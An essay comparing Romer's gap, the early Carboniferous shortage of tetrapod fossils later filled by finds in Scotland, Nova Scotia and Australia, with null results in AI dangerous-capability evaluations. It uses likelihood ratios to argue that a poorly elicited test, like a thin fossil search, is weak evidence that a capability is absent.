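# Romer's Gap and What It Means When AI Tests Find No Dangerous Capability

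## The fossil gap, the capability test and the inference they share

Romer's gap is a span of the early Carboniferous, from about 360 to 345 million years ago, from which palaeontologists had for decades found almost no fossils of four-limbed vertebrates. It is named after the American palaeontologist Alfred Sherwood Romer, who noticed the shortage in the 1950s. Some researchers thought the animals really were scarce then, while others suspected that too few people had searched the right rocks. From 2012 onwards, new fossils from Scotland largely supported the second view.

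AI developers and governments now search models for dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it can, for example, break into a computer network, and sometimes the model fails the test. How much that failure shows about the model depends on how good the test was, just as the shortage of fossils meant little until somebody asked how well collectors had looked. A search of the literature found no published work that compares the two cases, so the comparison has no established defenders or critics.

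### Tetrapods and the timescale

A tetrapod is a vertebrate with four limbs, or one descended from such an animal. Frogs, lizards, birds and people are tetrapods, and so are snakes and whales, whose ancestors had legs. In *Rebuilding a post-extinction world in the early Carboniferous*, Jennifer Clack, a Cambridge palaeontologist who spent much of her career on the earliest tetrapods, describes them more plainly as "vertebrates with limbs and fingers and toes".

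The oldest well-known tetrapods come from the late Devonian. Those from Greenland had more than five digits on a limb and kept fish-like features such as bony tail fins. By the late Viséan, some 30 million years later, tetrapods could walk on land, and they included early members of the lines that lead to modern amphibians and to reptiles, birds and mammals. Most of the changes that biologists want to understand about how vertebrates came ashore happened between these two periods.

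The dates below, rounded to one decimal place, come from the International Commission on Stratigraphy (2026), the body that maintains the official geological timescale.

| Interval | Began (million years ago) | Tetrapod fossils in hand before 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Late Devonian | 382.3 | Mainly aquatic animals, from a growing number of sites |
| Tournaisian | 358.9 | Two sites in the world |
| Viséan | 346.7 | Little from the early part, varied land-going animals by the end |

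The Devonian ended with a mass extinction, the Hangenberg Event, which wiped out many groups of fish. The Tournaisian, the first stage of the Carboniferous, came next. It lasted about 12 million years and makes up most of Romer's gap. The Viséan followed and ended 330.3 million years ago.

Published figures for the length of the gap differ, mostly because the gap has shrunk. Clack, Bennett and colleagues, in *Phylogenetic and Environmental Context of a Tournaisian Tetrapod Fauna*, described a hiatus of about 25 million years. *New U-Pb constraints and geochemistry of the East Kirkton Quarry, Scotland* gives the gap's earlier extent as roughly 360 to 336 million years ago and its current extent as roughly 360 to 345. Clack says the gap was filled "from the top down", with collectors finding Viséan animals first and working back towards the extinction.

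### What Romer noticed

Romer saw that the fossil record had good material from before and after the early Carboniferous but next to nothing from within it. *The Skeleton of the Lower Carboniferous Labyrinthodont Pholidogaster pisciformis* (Romer, 1964) shows how thin the evidence still was a few years later. The paper describes a single animal about 117 centimetres long, from an ironstone near Edinburgh. Although it had been dug up more than a century earlier, it was still the only articulated skeleton (one with its bones in their natural positions) described from the Lower Carboniferous for the labyrinthodonts, a large group of early amphibians. The only older amphibians Romer could list were the Devonian animals of East Greenland, a few small creatures and one skull.

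Romer thought the animals had existed despite this shortage. He wrote that crucial stages in the group's evolution "obviously occurred" during the Carboniferous, but that knowledge of them was "distressingly incomplete". He had good reason to think so, because tetrapods lived before and after the gap and the later ones descend from earlier ones, so at least one line must have survived through it. When later researchers argued that the gap was real, they meant that tetrapods had become rare, had dwindled to a few lineages, or had stayed off the land. "Absence" has this looser sense throughout the fossil case.

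### What a capability evaluation does

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when somebody makes it try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests as being about what AI systems "can and cannot do". It excludes studies that measure how much difference an AI assistant makes to the people using it. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a capability evaluation for an ability that could do serious harm. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, notes that developers base decisions about building and deploying systems on risk assessments of this sort. Its example of a possibly unacceptable risk is a system that can substantially help people mount cyberattacks.

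Cybersecurity also has a test that is safe to describe. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester sets up an isolated practice computer with a deliberate weakness and hides a long random string, the flag, where the model can reach it only by using that weakness. The model gets a short description of the machine and a way to type commands. If it returns the right string, it has almost certainly found and used the weakness, because a long random string is almost impossible to guess. If it gives up or runs out of time, the tester records a failure.

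A success is much stronger evidence than a failure here. One captured flag shows that the model can do the task, much as one jawbone in Tournaisian rock shows that an animal lived in the Tournaisian. Inability is only one of several possible causes of a failure. When the model fails every exercise in the set, the tester has a null result, which is a search or test that finds no instance of its target. A model that captures the easy flags but none of the hard ones also gives a null result for whatever ability the hard ones represent.

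Another important possible cause is the tester's own choices. Elicitation is what a tester does to bring an ability out, including the prompts, the tools, any extra training, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Carro and colleagues list many of the settings involved. The tester may reach the model through a bare programming interface or a consumer chat product, may turn the randomness of its output up or down, may or may not attach tools, and has to cap the amount of text it can produce or the number of queries it can make. Prompts can range from a plain question to one with worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. In the capture-the-flag case, one tester might allow the model ten commands and a single try, while another might allow a thousand commands, a file for notes and a fresh start after each dead end, yet both could report that they had tested the same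 model on the same exercises.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, argues that a statement about a model's capabilities "is really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out the elicitation. The audit draws on an observation by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour: models that fail on a bare question, without examples or tools, often succeed once testers elicit them better. Testing that draws out less than a model can do is called under-elicitation.

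Testers also have to distinguish what a model can do, its capability, from what it usually does, its tendency. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability testing, separately scores hazardous knowledge, resistance to attempts to extract it, and the harmfulness of the model's answers, because no one of these scores determines the others. A model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, or it may refuse most requests but give usable help on the few it answers. A refusal shows what the model tends to do under that prompt, so a tester who records it as a failed attempt wrongly reports that the model is unable to do the task.

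### The argument

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A search that finds nothing counts against the presence of a thing only so far as the search would have found it, had it been there.
2. Some researchers read Romer's gap as a real absence of animals, although the search behind it was poor.
3. Many capability evaluations are poor searches in a comparable way.
4. So the null results of those evaluations are weak evidence that the capability is absent.

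Premise 1 is a rule of probability, so it applies to lost keys as much as to fossils, and no discovery in Scotland or in an AI laboratory could overturn it. The detection probability is the chance that a given search would find the thing if it were there. The likelihood ratio expresses the premise in numbers by comparing how probable a result is if the thing is present with how probable it is if the thing is absent.

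Premise 2 makes two historical claims that need separate support. One is that some researchers read the gap as absence. A 2006 University of Washington release on work led by the palaeontologist Peter Ward described land-going vertebrates as having "all but disappeared" by 360 million years ago and attributed this to a fall in atmospheric oxygen. Abe (2006) reported the result for NASA under the title *Romer's Gap Confirmed*. Other researchers took the contrast between the animals on either side of the gap as a sign that the extinction had served as a "reset", the word used in *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution*.

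The other claim is that the search was poor. *Earliest Carboniferous tetrapod and arthropod faunas from Scotland populate Romer's Gap* (Smithson, Wood and colleagues, 2012) gives the plainest support for it. Before the finds it reports, only two sites had produced Tournaisian tetrapods, which is very few for a span of 12 million years. The Scottish site had one skeleton, and the Nova Scotian site had loose bones, many of them hard to identify.

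The belief that the gap held no tetrapods may also have affected how one researcher dated a fossil. Marshall, Reeves and colleagues, in *Placing the Scottish Romer's Gap tetrapods within a Tournaisian time frame*, re-examined the age of *Pederpes*, the animal from that single Scottish skeleton. An earlier compilation had put it at the very end of the Tournaisian, which on that scheme was above the gap. Marshall and colleagues place it much lower, at the base of the stage's middle part. They could not tell how the earlier date was reached, but they suggest it might simply have rested on the assumption that the gap was empty. This is a conjecture about one date, but if it is right, that assumption helped to hide evidence of a tetrapod within the gap.

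Premise 3 is the most open to dispute. Whether an evaluation is a poor search depends on how often it would catch a model that has the ability, which has to be measured for each test. General criticisms of testing don't settle this. The *Singapore Consensus* correctly notes that research benchmarks fail to capture the complexities of the real world, but that leaves open whether they overstate or understate what models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that evaluations of chemical and biological risks mostly examine one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several, and that it remains unclear whether the results understate or overstate the danger.

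The strength of a null result depends heavily on whether the test is easier or harder than the real task. Suppose a written exam is easier than the laboratory work it stands in for. A model that passes may still be useless at the bench, so a pass overstates the danger. But if a model fails the exam after a serious effort to elicit its best answers, that is fairly strong evidence that it can't do the laboratory work. The word "many" in premise 3 therefore matters, because the conclusion applies only to evaluations that are poor searches.

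The argument is also slightly odd in that its conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 without the fossils. If we learn little from a search that would probably have missed its target, and a given evaluation is such a search, then we learn little from its null result. The fossil case can offer an example of competent people building explanations on a thin search, and some idea of what makes a search thin and how one finds out. Whether that is worth much depends on the phrase "in a comparable way", and so on how closely failing to find a fossil resembles failing to find a dangerous capability.

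### Weak evidence, no evidence and evidence of presence

Critics of a null result often fail to distinguish between three verdicts on it. Suppose a model captures no flags, and someone then checks how the test was run.

If a software fault had stopped every command from reaching the practice computer, even the strongest model would have scored zero, so the result should not change what the tester believes about the model's ability. If the commands got through but the model had one short attempt and no tools, the result is weak evidence of inability. Some capable models would have succeeded under those conditions, so the tester should lean slightly further towards inability than before. The argument's conclusion is about this second case. Several weak results can add up if they come from tests that would miss the ability for different reasons.

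Neither discovery is evidence that the model *can* break into computers. Having an ability can ordinarily only make a null result less likely, so a null result by itself is no reason to think the model has the ability. Learning that a test was poor only removes a reason to think the model lacks it. The tester is left with the evidence they had before the test, such as the performance of similar models, which may support either conclusion.

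The fossil case makes this easy to get wrong because the criticism of the search and the new bones arrived together. Smithson and colleagues could call the gap an artefact of "collection failure" because they had new tetrapod fossils as evidence. If they had reported only that hardly anyone had looked in Tournaisian rocks, the low-oxygen account would have lost some of its support, but we still would not have known how many tetrapods lived then.

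## What explained Romer's gap, and what filled it

Palaeontologists have proposed three explanations for the missing animals. *A Diverse Tetrapod Fauna at the Base of 'Romer's Gap'* (Anderson, Smithson and colleagues, 2015) calls them environmental, taphonomic and collection failure. The environmental explanation is that conditions after the Devonian were so bad that few tetrapods lived, or few lived on land. The taphonomic explanation, named for the processes that determine whether remains survive in rock, is that the animals lived but hardly any of their remains became fossils. Collection failure means that the fossils exist but people haven't searched for them enough.

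All three explanations predict that museums will hold few fossils if few people have searched, so nobody could tell the explanations apart using the small collections that existed before 2012. Their predictions differ only after a more thorough search.

| Explanation | What a harder search of Tournaisian rock should find | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile environment | Few tetrapods, of few kinds, mostly living in water | Separate signs of bad conditions, and a shortage of other land animals |
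| Poor preservation | Still very little, and most of it broken or sorted by size | A few unusual beds that hold most of the good material |
| Collection failure | More finds with more effort, even in rocks that geologists had already examined | Little earlier searching in rocks of the right age and type |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A harsh climate could have reduced the numbers of animals that already fossilised badly, and whose fossils lay in rocks that few collectors visited.

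### The low-oxygen hypothesis

The best-known environmental explanation came from Peter Ward's team in 2006. According to the University of Washington release, the team found that non-marine arthropods, mostly insects and spiders, had a gap in their fossil record at the same time as the tetrapods. Both groups had spread onto land, dwindled and then returned in greater variety. The team compared this pattern with a model of past atmospheric oxygen. In the model, oxygen fell from about 22 percent of the air 415 million years ago, close to today's level, to between 10 and 13 percent by 360 million years ago. It stayed low for 30 million years, long enough to cover the gap. Ward suggested that the first land vertebrates had poor lungs and struggled when the oxygen fell.

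The arthropod gap was separate support for the low-oxygen hypothesis only if people had searched properly for arthropods. It was sensible to reason that if a lack of oxygen held back air-breathing vertebrates, it should have held back unrelated air-breathers too, and the arthropod record seemed to fit. But a lack of collectors would produce the same pattern, because insects and tetrapods that died on the same floodplain end up in the same kinds of rock, and someone who never visits those rocks finds neither. Abe's notice for NASA called the result "supportive evidence", which was fairer than the word "Confirmed" in its title.

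At least one Tournaisian tetrapod was already public by then. Clack had announced *Pederpes*, the single Scottish skeleton, in 2002. One animal didn't refute Ward's claim that land vertebrates had become very rare, but with only two productive sites in the world, nobody could say how rare they had been.

The arthropod argument lost most of its force in 2012, when Smithson and colleagues reported new arthropods and tetrapods, including land-living forms, from Tournaisian rocks in Scotland. Clack's *Rebuilding a post-extinction world in the early Carboniferous* reports that later work there produced at least three previously unknown arthropods. The two gaps began to close at the same time and in the same places, as we would expect if the same lack of searching had caused both.

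Researchers also revised the oxygen figures. Anderson and colleagues cite later estimates that oxygen was only slightly below today's level during the gap and had been rising since a low point in the Frasnian, the first stage of the Late Devonian. *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* notes that the oldest known bones of limbed tetrapods also date from the Frasnian. On the revised figures, tetrapods already existed when oxygen was at its lowest, and the gap in their fossil record came while oxygen was recovering.

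The older, low-oxygen explanation still lasted for a while. *Rise of the Earliest Tetrapods* (2011) described its results as a "re-confirmation" of the gap as a low-oxygen interval, although its updated model estimated higher oxygen levels than the previous version had.

Charcoal offers a check that doesn't depend on such models. Vegetation burns only if the air holds enough oxygen, so charcoal in a rock puts a lower limit on the oxygen level at the time of the fire. Tarlach's *Tetrapod Triumph! Solving Mystery Of First Land Vertebrates* reports that Clack's team analysed fossil charcoal and found further evidence against a collapse of oxygen in the Tournaisian. *A Tournaisian (earliest Carboniferous) conglomerate-preserved non-marine faunal assemblage* (Clack, Bennett and colleagues, 2019) also reports charcoal in the same river deposit as a rich collection of bones, so fires were burning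 near where those animals lived.

Clack also questioned whether low oxygen would have had the effect Ward proposed. The oxygen in water depends on the oxygen in the air above it, so if the atmosphere had lost oxygen, lakes and seas would have been even shorter of it. An animal able to breathe air might then have had more reason to leave the water. Anderson and colleagues add that if the tetrapods had all retreated into water, collectors should have found more of their fossils, because aquatic animals are more likely to fossilise.

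This argument shows that low oxygen need not have kept animals off the land, but it doesn't rule out a shortage severe enough to hurt tetrapods both in and out of the water. The charcoal and the new arthropods are stronger evidence against Ward's hypothesis.

### The search in Scotland

Tim Smithson began looking for early Carboniferous fossils in the Scottish Borders in 1988 and focused on Tournaisian rocks from 1993. He wasn't working in academia in the late 1980s and searched in his own time, choosing sites by their age and the environment in which the rock had formed. Clack says he found what he was looking for in 2006, in a sequence of rocks called the Ballagan Formation, and that the whole search took 25 years.

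By Clack's dating, a knowledgeable collector searched well-chosen rocks for about 18 years before he succeeded. He was working alone in his spare time, so he couldn't cover much ground. Still, anyone reviewing his progress in 2000 would have recorded another null result, and might have taken it as evidence of a real absence.

Smithson then brought in Stan Wood, a professional fossil collector who had discovered many of Scotland's Carboniferous sites. They concentrated on the shore at Burnmouth, north of Berwick-upon-Tweed, and on Willie's Hole, a spot a few miles inland in the bed of the river Whiteadder.

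Burnmouth comes closest to a controlled comparison, because geologists had long known the site. The beds there are almost vertical, so a walk of about 500 metres along the shore crosses most of the Tournaisian. An earlier British Geological Survey memoir recorded that plant fragments were common but that fish fragments had turned up in only two beds. By 2019, Clack and colleagues had counted at least 11 beds with vertebrate bones, seven of which contained tetrapods. More searching of the same rock had turned up more fossils, as we would expect if the gap came from a failure to collect them.

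Smithson and colleagues reported the first results in their 2012 paper. These included a hand or foot from Burnmouth, pictured in the project's poster *New terrestrial limbed vertebrate fossils from Scotland populate Romer's Gap*. It has five digits, like the limbs of later land animals, whereas the Greenland tetrapods had more. Willie's Hole produced a large animal that National Museums Scotland calls "Ribbo", after its many prominent ribs. The conclusion that the gap was due to collection failure was based on these finds.

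A publicly funded project followed from 2012 to 2016 and included specialists in sediments, pollen and ancient climate as well as bones. In 2015 the museum's team diverted part of the river to excavate Willie's Hole. In 2016 Clack and colleagues named five new species from the two sites: *Perittodus apsconditus*, *Koilops herma*, *Ossirarus kierani*, *Diploradus austiumensis* and *Aytonerpeton microps*. Tarlach reports that they also had fragments from at least seven other kinds of animal.

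None of the five is closely related to the others. Two may be early members of the amphibian line, and the other three belong to more distant branches. This counts against the idea that only a few lineages survived the Tournaisian, since a few small excavations would be unlikely to uncover such different animals if there had been little variety. The Burnmouth specimens came from rocks associated with fossil soils. Clack thought the animals probably spent at least part of their time on land, sheltering under plants and eating arthropods, though she cautioned that the evidence was not conclusive.

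One of the finds was an accident. Ben Otoo, a former master's student of Clack's, was working on a block of Burnmouth rock that contained pieces of lungfish. He had it scanned by micro-CT, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays. The scan showed the jaws and snout of a tiny tetrapod inside, which nobody could have seen from the surface, however carefully they looked.

The densest deposit the team described is a layer of river gravel at Burnmouth, about 20 centimetres thick. In a 2019 paper, Clack and colleagues dated it to roughly 350 million years ago, nine million years after the Devonian ended, on the cautious assumption that the rocks at Burnmouth built up at a steady rate. Collectors took about 600 catalogued specimens from at most about a cubic metre of it. Besides tetrapods, the material includes lungfish, other fish and scraps that nobody can place, and the researchers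 could assign only about half of it to a major group. The tetrapod bones range from very small to larger than anything known from *Crassigyrinus*, a big-headed aquatic predator of the later Carboniferous.

The deposit took up only a cubic metre of the cliff, so a collector could walk past without noticing it. A large rockfall destroyed the exposure in the spring of 2018, and anyone who began searching Burnmouth in 2019 would not have found the deposit however hard they looked.

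### The bones from Blue Beach

In Nova Scotia, people had found the bones decades earlier. Donald Baird, an American palaeontologist, first visited the province in 1956 and collected there for some 30 years, including at Blue Beach, one of the two sites that had produced Tournaisian tetrapods before 2012. Nobody described his Blue Beach material during his lifetime. According to the project page for Clack and colleagues' 2016 paper, a large collection of limb and girdle bones from the province had not been studied "in any depth".

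Fossils are hard to collect at Blue Beach, which lies on an estuary off the Bay of Fundy. Tides of more than 15 metres cover the fossil beds for most of the day, leaving only a few hours, twice daily, for collecting. The tides also expose new fossils and soon destroy them. Visiting teams would pay for several weeks in the field and go home with isolated bones, which were hard to identify without a more complete skeleton for comparison, so researchers seldom went back.

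That changed when local people began collecting regularly in the late 1990s and then set up a museum beside the beach. They could walk the shore often enough to pick up what each tide uncovered. Anderson and colleagues eventually listed 37 specimens from the local collection and older ones. These specimens included the first sets of bones from the site that each clearly belonged to a single animal.

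One of those specimens is a humerus, the upper arm bone, that Baird collected in 1980. No one recognised its distinctive shape until the local museum found a second, better-preserved example. Anderson and colleagues assign both to the whatcheeriids, the group of early tetrapods that includes *Pederpes*. So for years a researcher could have searched the collections for a whatcheeriid from Blue Beach and found none, even though the bone was already there.

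Anderson told Joel (2015), in *Closing a gap in the tetrapod fossil record*, that the gap was "simply a failure of collection". At Blue Beach, though, people had collected some of the evidence but had not described it or had not known what it was. Anderson also said that tons of fossil-bearing rock still awaited preparation.

### How much preservation mattered

Popular accounts tend to present the gap as a simple case of not looking in the right place. Clack explained to Tarlach why no one had looked: the rocks had no commercial value, so miners had never dug into them. "Nothing was found in them," she said, "so no one looked for anything in them."

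*New U-Pb constraints and geochemistry of the East Kirkton Quarry, Scotland* explains that coal mining helped people find tetrapods in later Carboniferous rocks, because miners broke up huge amounts of stone close to the coal seams. Coal swamps also preserved their animals unusually well, because the water was still. The Tournaisian rocks lacked these advantages, so a comparison of the two periods that ignores them will make the Tournaisian look emptier than it was.

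Clack's remark goes too far if taken literally, since Baird and geologists at Burnmouth did look, and Smithson looked for many years before finding much. She is describing how poor results discouraged the searching that might have improved them.

Poor preservation helped keep that circle going. The water that laid down the Blue Beach rocks moved fast enough to pull skeletons apart and left mainly the bones of larger animals. Footprints show that small tetrapods lived there too, but very few of their bones have been found. At Burnmouth, the river rolled and wore down many of the bones before burying them in one small patch of gravel. If Tournaisian rocks had been full of complete skeletons, someone would have noticed much sooner, even without mining.

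Poor preservation is also a weak explanation for the later finds. Regular collecting at both Burnmouth and Blue Beach produced far more fossils than occasional visits had, and the extra effort would have made little difference if the fossils had never formed. Preservation probably made the fossils scattered and hard to recognise, and lack of searching then made a thin record look empty.

Most of the researchers who filled the gap attribute it mainly to a lack of searching, but their papers aren't independent of one another. Smithson and Clack co-wrote the 2012, 2015, 2016 and 2019 studies, and people who have spent years finding fossils in a supposedly barren interval have some reason to favour that explanation. The counts of bones and beds are therefore better evidence than the number of papers that agree. *New U-Pb constraints*, by a different group, is more cautious. It says that the exact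 causes are not fully understood and that researchers frequently attribute the gap to biases in both sampling and preservation.

### New dates and disputed claws

In 2025, new dates for a known fossil site seemed to fill part of the gap without any new digging. East Kirkton, a quarry west of Edinburgh, is famous for its varied tetrapods. Researchers had dated them, mainly from plant remains and spores, to between about 330 and 335.5 million years ago. *New U-Pb constraints* reports dates for zircons in samples of the rock from the National Museum of Scotland. Zircons are tiny crystals that trap uranium when they form. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the proportions of the two give the crystal's age. Seven dates from the layer that holds most of the tetrapods averaged 341 million years, with an uncertainty of 3 million.

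The team concluded that the animals lived within Romer's gap, but the figure of 341 million years is a maximum age. Rivers and mudflows carry old crystals into new deposits, so a layer of sediment can be younger than the youngest crystal in it, though not older. Three grains from the same sample averaged 322 million years, although the researchers suspect that such grains had lost lead, which would make them look too young. Even if the animals are 341 million years old, they lived after the gap as it is currently defined and fall inside it only under an older, longer definition.

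Footprints on a sandstone slab from Victoria, Australia, help fill the gap more directly. Two amateur collectors found the slab on a riverbank, and *Earliest amniote tracks* describes the prints. An animal left one print, rain pitted the mud, and then animals of the same kind crossed it twice more as it dried. Each foot had five toes. The rocks date from the early Tournaisian, probably between 358.9 and 354 million years ago, so animals were walking on land in the first five million years after the Devonian.

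The animal's identity is less certain. The researchers identify it as an amniote, the group that contains reptiles, birds and mammals, partly because the prints show sharp claws. The oldest amniote fossils previously known were 35 to 40 million years younger. Genetic comparisons of living animals suggest that amniotes arose tens of millions of years after their ancestors split from those of amphibians. If amniotes existed at the very start of the Carboniferous, that split must have happened well before the end of the Devonian, and many lineages must have survived the extinction that ended that period.

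The case for an amniote rests heavily on the claws. The researchers knew of a few living frogs and salamanders with clawed or hardened toes, but of no clawed animal among the amniotes' close extinct relatives. They also relied on the shape of the whole foot, which resembles later prints that specialists attribute to early reptiles. They wrote that there was "no evidential basis" for dismissing the resemblance as convergence, in which similar feet evolve separately.

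Work published in 2026 has supplied some. *Westlothiana*, known as Lizzie, is an East Kirkton animal with claw-like toes that researchers had for decades treated as an early amniote or a close relative. Ben Igielman, Xavier Jenkins and colleagues scanned its crushed skeleton with intense X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. SciTechDaily's *This 345-Million-Year-Old Fossil Fooled Scientists for Decades* (2026) reports that they found bony internal gills and a fish-like mouth with thousands of tiny teeth. They concluded that Lizzie lived at least partly in water and belonged to a much older branch of the family tree. *Synchrotron scans of Lizzie, a famous Scottish fossil, reveal a bony gill* (Jeremia, 2026) adds that this branch split off before the amphibian and amniote lines divided. The published review file shows that the researchers, even with the scans, still placed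 Lizzie on the amniote side in the first version of the paper and moved it only later.

Other studies also suggest that claws were not unique to amniotes. *Amniote traits and terrestriality in an early amphibian*, a 2026 preprint, describes *Eugyrinus*, a member of the amphibian line with clawed limbs that lived in Lancashire about 319 million years ago. Marjanović (2026), in *The origin of Amniota in phylogenetic context*, places all the microsaurs, a group of small early tetrapods, among the amphibians. The footprint researchers had noted that microsaurs apparently had claws but thought they might be amniotes. If Marjanović is right, microsaurs are another clawed group outside the amniotes, though he warns that support for the trees in his analysis is generally low.

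The Australian animal may still have been an amniote. Lizzie and *Eugyrinus* both lived well after it, and the argument from the shape of the foot still stands. But claws alone are no longer enough to identify it as an amniote, and the proposed dates for the amniote and amphibian lines are less secure than they looked in 2025. The dispute matters less for Romer's gap itself, because whatever made the prints had four limbs and walked on land during the Tournaisian.

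The slab also matters because it comes from Australia. *Can We Reliably Calibrate Deep Nodes in the Tetrapod Tree?* points out that nearly all tetrapod fossils from the Late Devonian to the Middle Permian come from North America and Europe, which then formed a single landmass near the equator. Researchers have put far less work into other regions. The finds in Scotland and Nova Scotia did not reduce this imbalance because they came from the same landmass, and one Australian slab barely reduces it.

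### What may still be real

The extinction at the end of the Devonian was real, and it affected more than fish. *Rise of the Earliest Tetrapods* reports that marine invertebrates fell from about 585 genera in the Early Devonian to fewer than 400 in the early Carboniferous. That decline spans two extinctions and tens of millions of years, so the later one can't account for all of it. But the figures are for shelly sea animals, which have a much fuller fossil record than tetrapods.

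The evidence from fish is more mixed. *A Fish and Tetrapod Fauna from Romer's Gap* notes that until recently researchers knew of few Tournaisian fish sites, and that the fish from them looked impoverished compared with those of the Viséan. Further searching in Scotland has partly changed this by turning up more than seven new kinds of lungfish and more than ten of sharks and their relatives. *The swimming trace Undichna from the latest Devonian Hangenberg Sandstone* (2021) reports that vertebrate remains of any sort are extremely scarce in Morocco after the extinction. However, that scarcity continues to the top of the Carboniferous rocks there, so local conditions may be responsible.

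It is harder to say how badly the extinction hit tetrapods. Fossils from before and after it have weakened the older idea that only a few lineages survived and then spread. *The smallest known Devonian tetrapod shows unexpectedly derived features* (2020) lists animals from the last stage of the Devonian that already resembled *Pederpes* and other supposedly later forms. At Blue Beach, bones like those of the Devonian animals *Acanthostega* and *Ichthyostega* lie in the same rocks as Carboniferous-type bones. Per Ahlberg, a palaeontologist at Uppsala University who was not involved in the Blue Beach study, told Joel that the two sets of animals "grade fairly smoothly into each other".

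The evidence from Anderson and colleagues shows that some tetrapod groups survived the extinction, which is a slightly weaker claim than their inference that some tetrapods passed through it unaffected. They identified most of the bones only to broad groups, and a broad group can survive while losing most of its species. A single humerus shows that some whatcheeriids were alive in the Tournaisian, but we can't tell from it how many whatcheeriid species had died out a few million years earlier.

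It is also uncertain whether vertebrates became smaller after the extinction, as some researchers have argued, because the fossil collections are still small enough for one deposit to change the apparent pattern. None of the five species named in 2016 had a skull longer than about 3 inches, but the gravel at Burnmouth then produced large tetrapods and the biggest Carboniferous lungfish yet found. Small animals may still have been more common than before.

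The earliest Tournaisian is the best remaining candidate for a real shortage. The bones are unevenly spread through the stage. At Burnmouth, two of the richest beds lie about 340 and 383 metres above the end of the Devonian, which puts them eight or nine million years after the extinction if the rocks built up steadily. Blue Beach appears to be older than most of the Scottish material, but Anderson and colleagues place its beds some way above the bottom of the stage. The same rock formation continues down into the Devonian a few kilometres to the northwest, but when they wrote, nobody had found vertebrate fossils there large enough to see without a microscope.

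Clack thought that the gap, if there was one, was "probably short and quickly filled". The Australian footprints fit that view, since they may date from the years when bones are scarcest. But one slab can show only that tetrapods were present, not that they were common. A stretch of cliff with no fossils is weak evidence that tetrapods were rare. A bed from those years with many fish of similar size but no tetrapods would be much stronger evidence.

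## When finding nothing is evidence of absence

Fish fossils in a bed without tetrapods would show that the bed could preserve animals of that size and that collectors could find them, which a cliff with no fossils can't show. The search of the fish bed was therefore more likely to find tetrapods if they had been there, so finding none is stronger evidence that they were absent. Simple arithmetic can show how much stronger, using each search's chance of success.

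In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, the philosopher Matthew Brewer traces the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to an 1895 article by Thomas Sheppard. Henry Howorth had suggested that Danish pirates, not glaciers, brought certain foreign boulders to England, and had asked where the glacier's ridge of debris was. Sheppard replied that a missing ridge would not rule out an ice sheet, and credited the slogan to the Scottish geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself used the lack of evidence to argue against a theory that the sea had once flooded Scotland. He wrote that such a flood "should have left traces of itself in innumerable localities".

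Both men could be right. A glacier might well leave no ridge that anyone can find today, but it would be very surprising if a sea that covered a country left hardly any beaches or wave-cut cliffs.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the thing is present, divided by its probability if the thing is absent. A ratio above 1 favours presence, a ratio below 1 favours absence, and a ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The updated odds that the thing is present are the odds held before the search multiplied by the ratio.

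If a search never gives false alarms and has probability *d* of detecting something that is present, it finds nothing with probability 1 − *d* when the thing is present and with certainty when it is absent. The likelihood ratio of a null result is therefore 1 − *d*. For a search that would succeed nine times in ten, the ratio is 0.1, so finding nothing cuts the odds of presence to a tenth of their previous value. For one that would succeed once in a hundred, the ratio is 0.99, so finding nothing barely changes the odds.

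Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, explains in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* why finding nothing in a real search must lower the probability that the thing sought is there. Suppose a collector thinks a bed has a 50 percent chance of holding tetrapods, and that a search would find them 20 percent of the time if they were there. The collector then has a 10 percent chance of a find, which would raise the probability of tetrapods to 100 percent. The other 90 percent of the time, the collector finds nothing and the probability falls to about 44 percent. The weighted average of the two results is 50 percent, the same as the starting estimate, because the collector had already taken both possibilities into account. Since a find would raise the probability, finding nothing must lower it, but the fall is small when a find was unlikely.

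By the same rule, it is usually a mistake to treat finding nothing as evidence that something is hidden. At a congressional hearing in February 1942, a questioner pointed out to the California politician Earl Warren that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were waiting for the right moment. Yudkowsky answers that a secret network might hold back, but people with no such network are even less likely to commit sabotage, so the absence of sabotage counted against Warren's theory. A tester who treats a model's failures as a sign of hidden ability usually makes the same mistake.

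This argument shows only that a null result should lower our belief that the thing we looked for is there. Stephens (2011) reaches the same conclusion in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* and adds that the proof doesn't show how far belief should fall. Other evidence may also outweigh the null result.

### One find against many failures

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) used this approach to explain why missing fossils are usually weak evidence. He compared the hypothesis that two species share an ancestor with the hypothesis that they arose separately. If they share an ancestor and evolved by small steps, intermediate forms must once have existed. If they arose separately, a given intermediate form would still have existed with some probability *q*. Let *a* be the chance that an expedition finds a fossil of that form if it existed.

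The expedition succeeds with probability *a* if the species share an ancestor, and with probability *aq* if they don't. Dividing the first by the second cancels *a*, so a find has a likelihood ratio of 1/*q*, however poor the search was. A failure has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *a*)/(1 − *aq*), which is close to 1 when *a* is small.

If *a* and *q* are both 0.1, one find favours common ancestry by 10 to 1, while one failure favours separate ancestry by only 1.1 to 1. About 24 failures would balance one find, but only if each came from an independent search for a different intermediate form.

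The evidence is even more lopsided for Romer's gap, because the dispute was about whether the animals were there at all, and finding their bones proves that they were. As Strevens (2008) notes in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on Sober's paper, such a find settles the matter even among people who disagree about how good the search was. A captured flag is almost equally strong evidence that a model has a capability.

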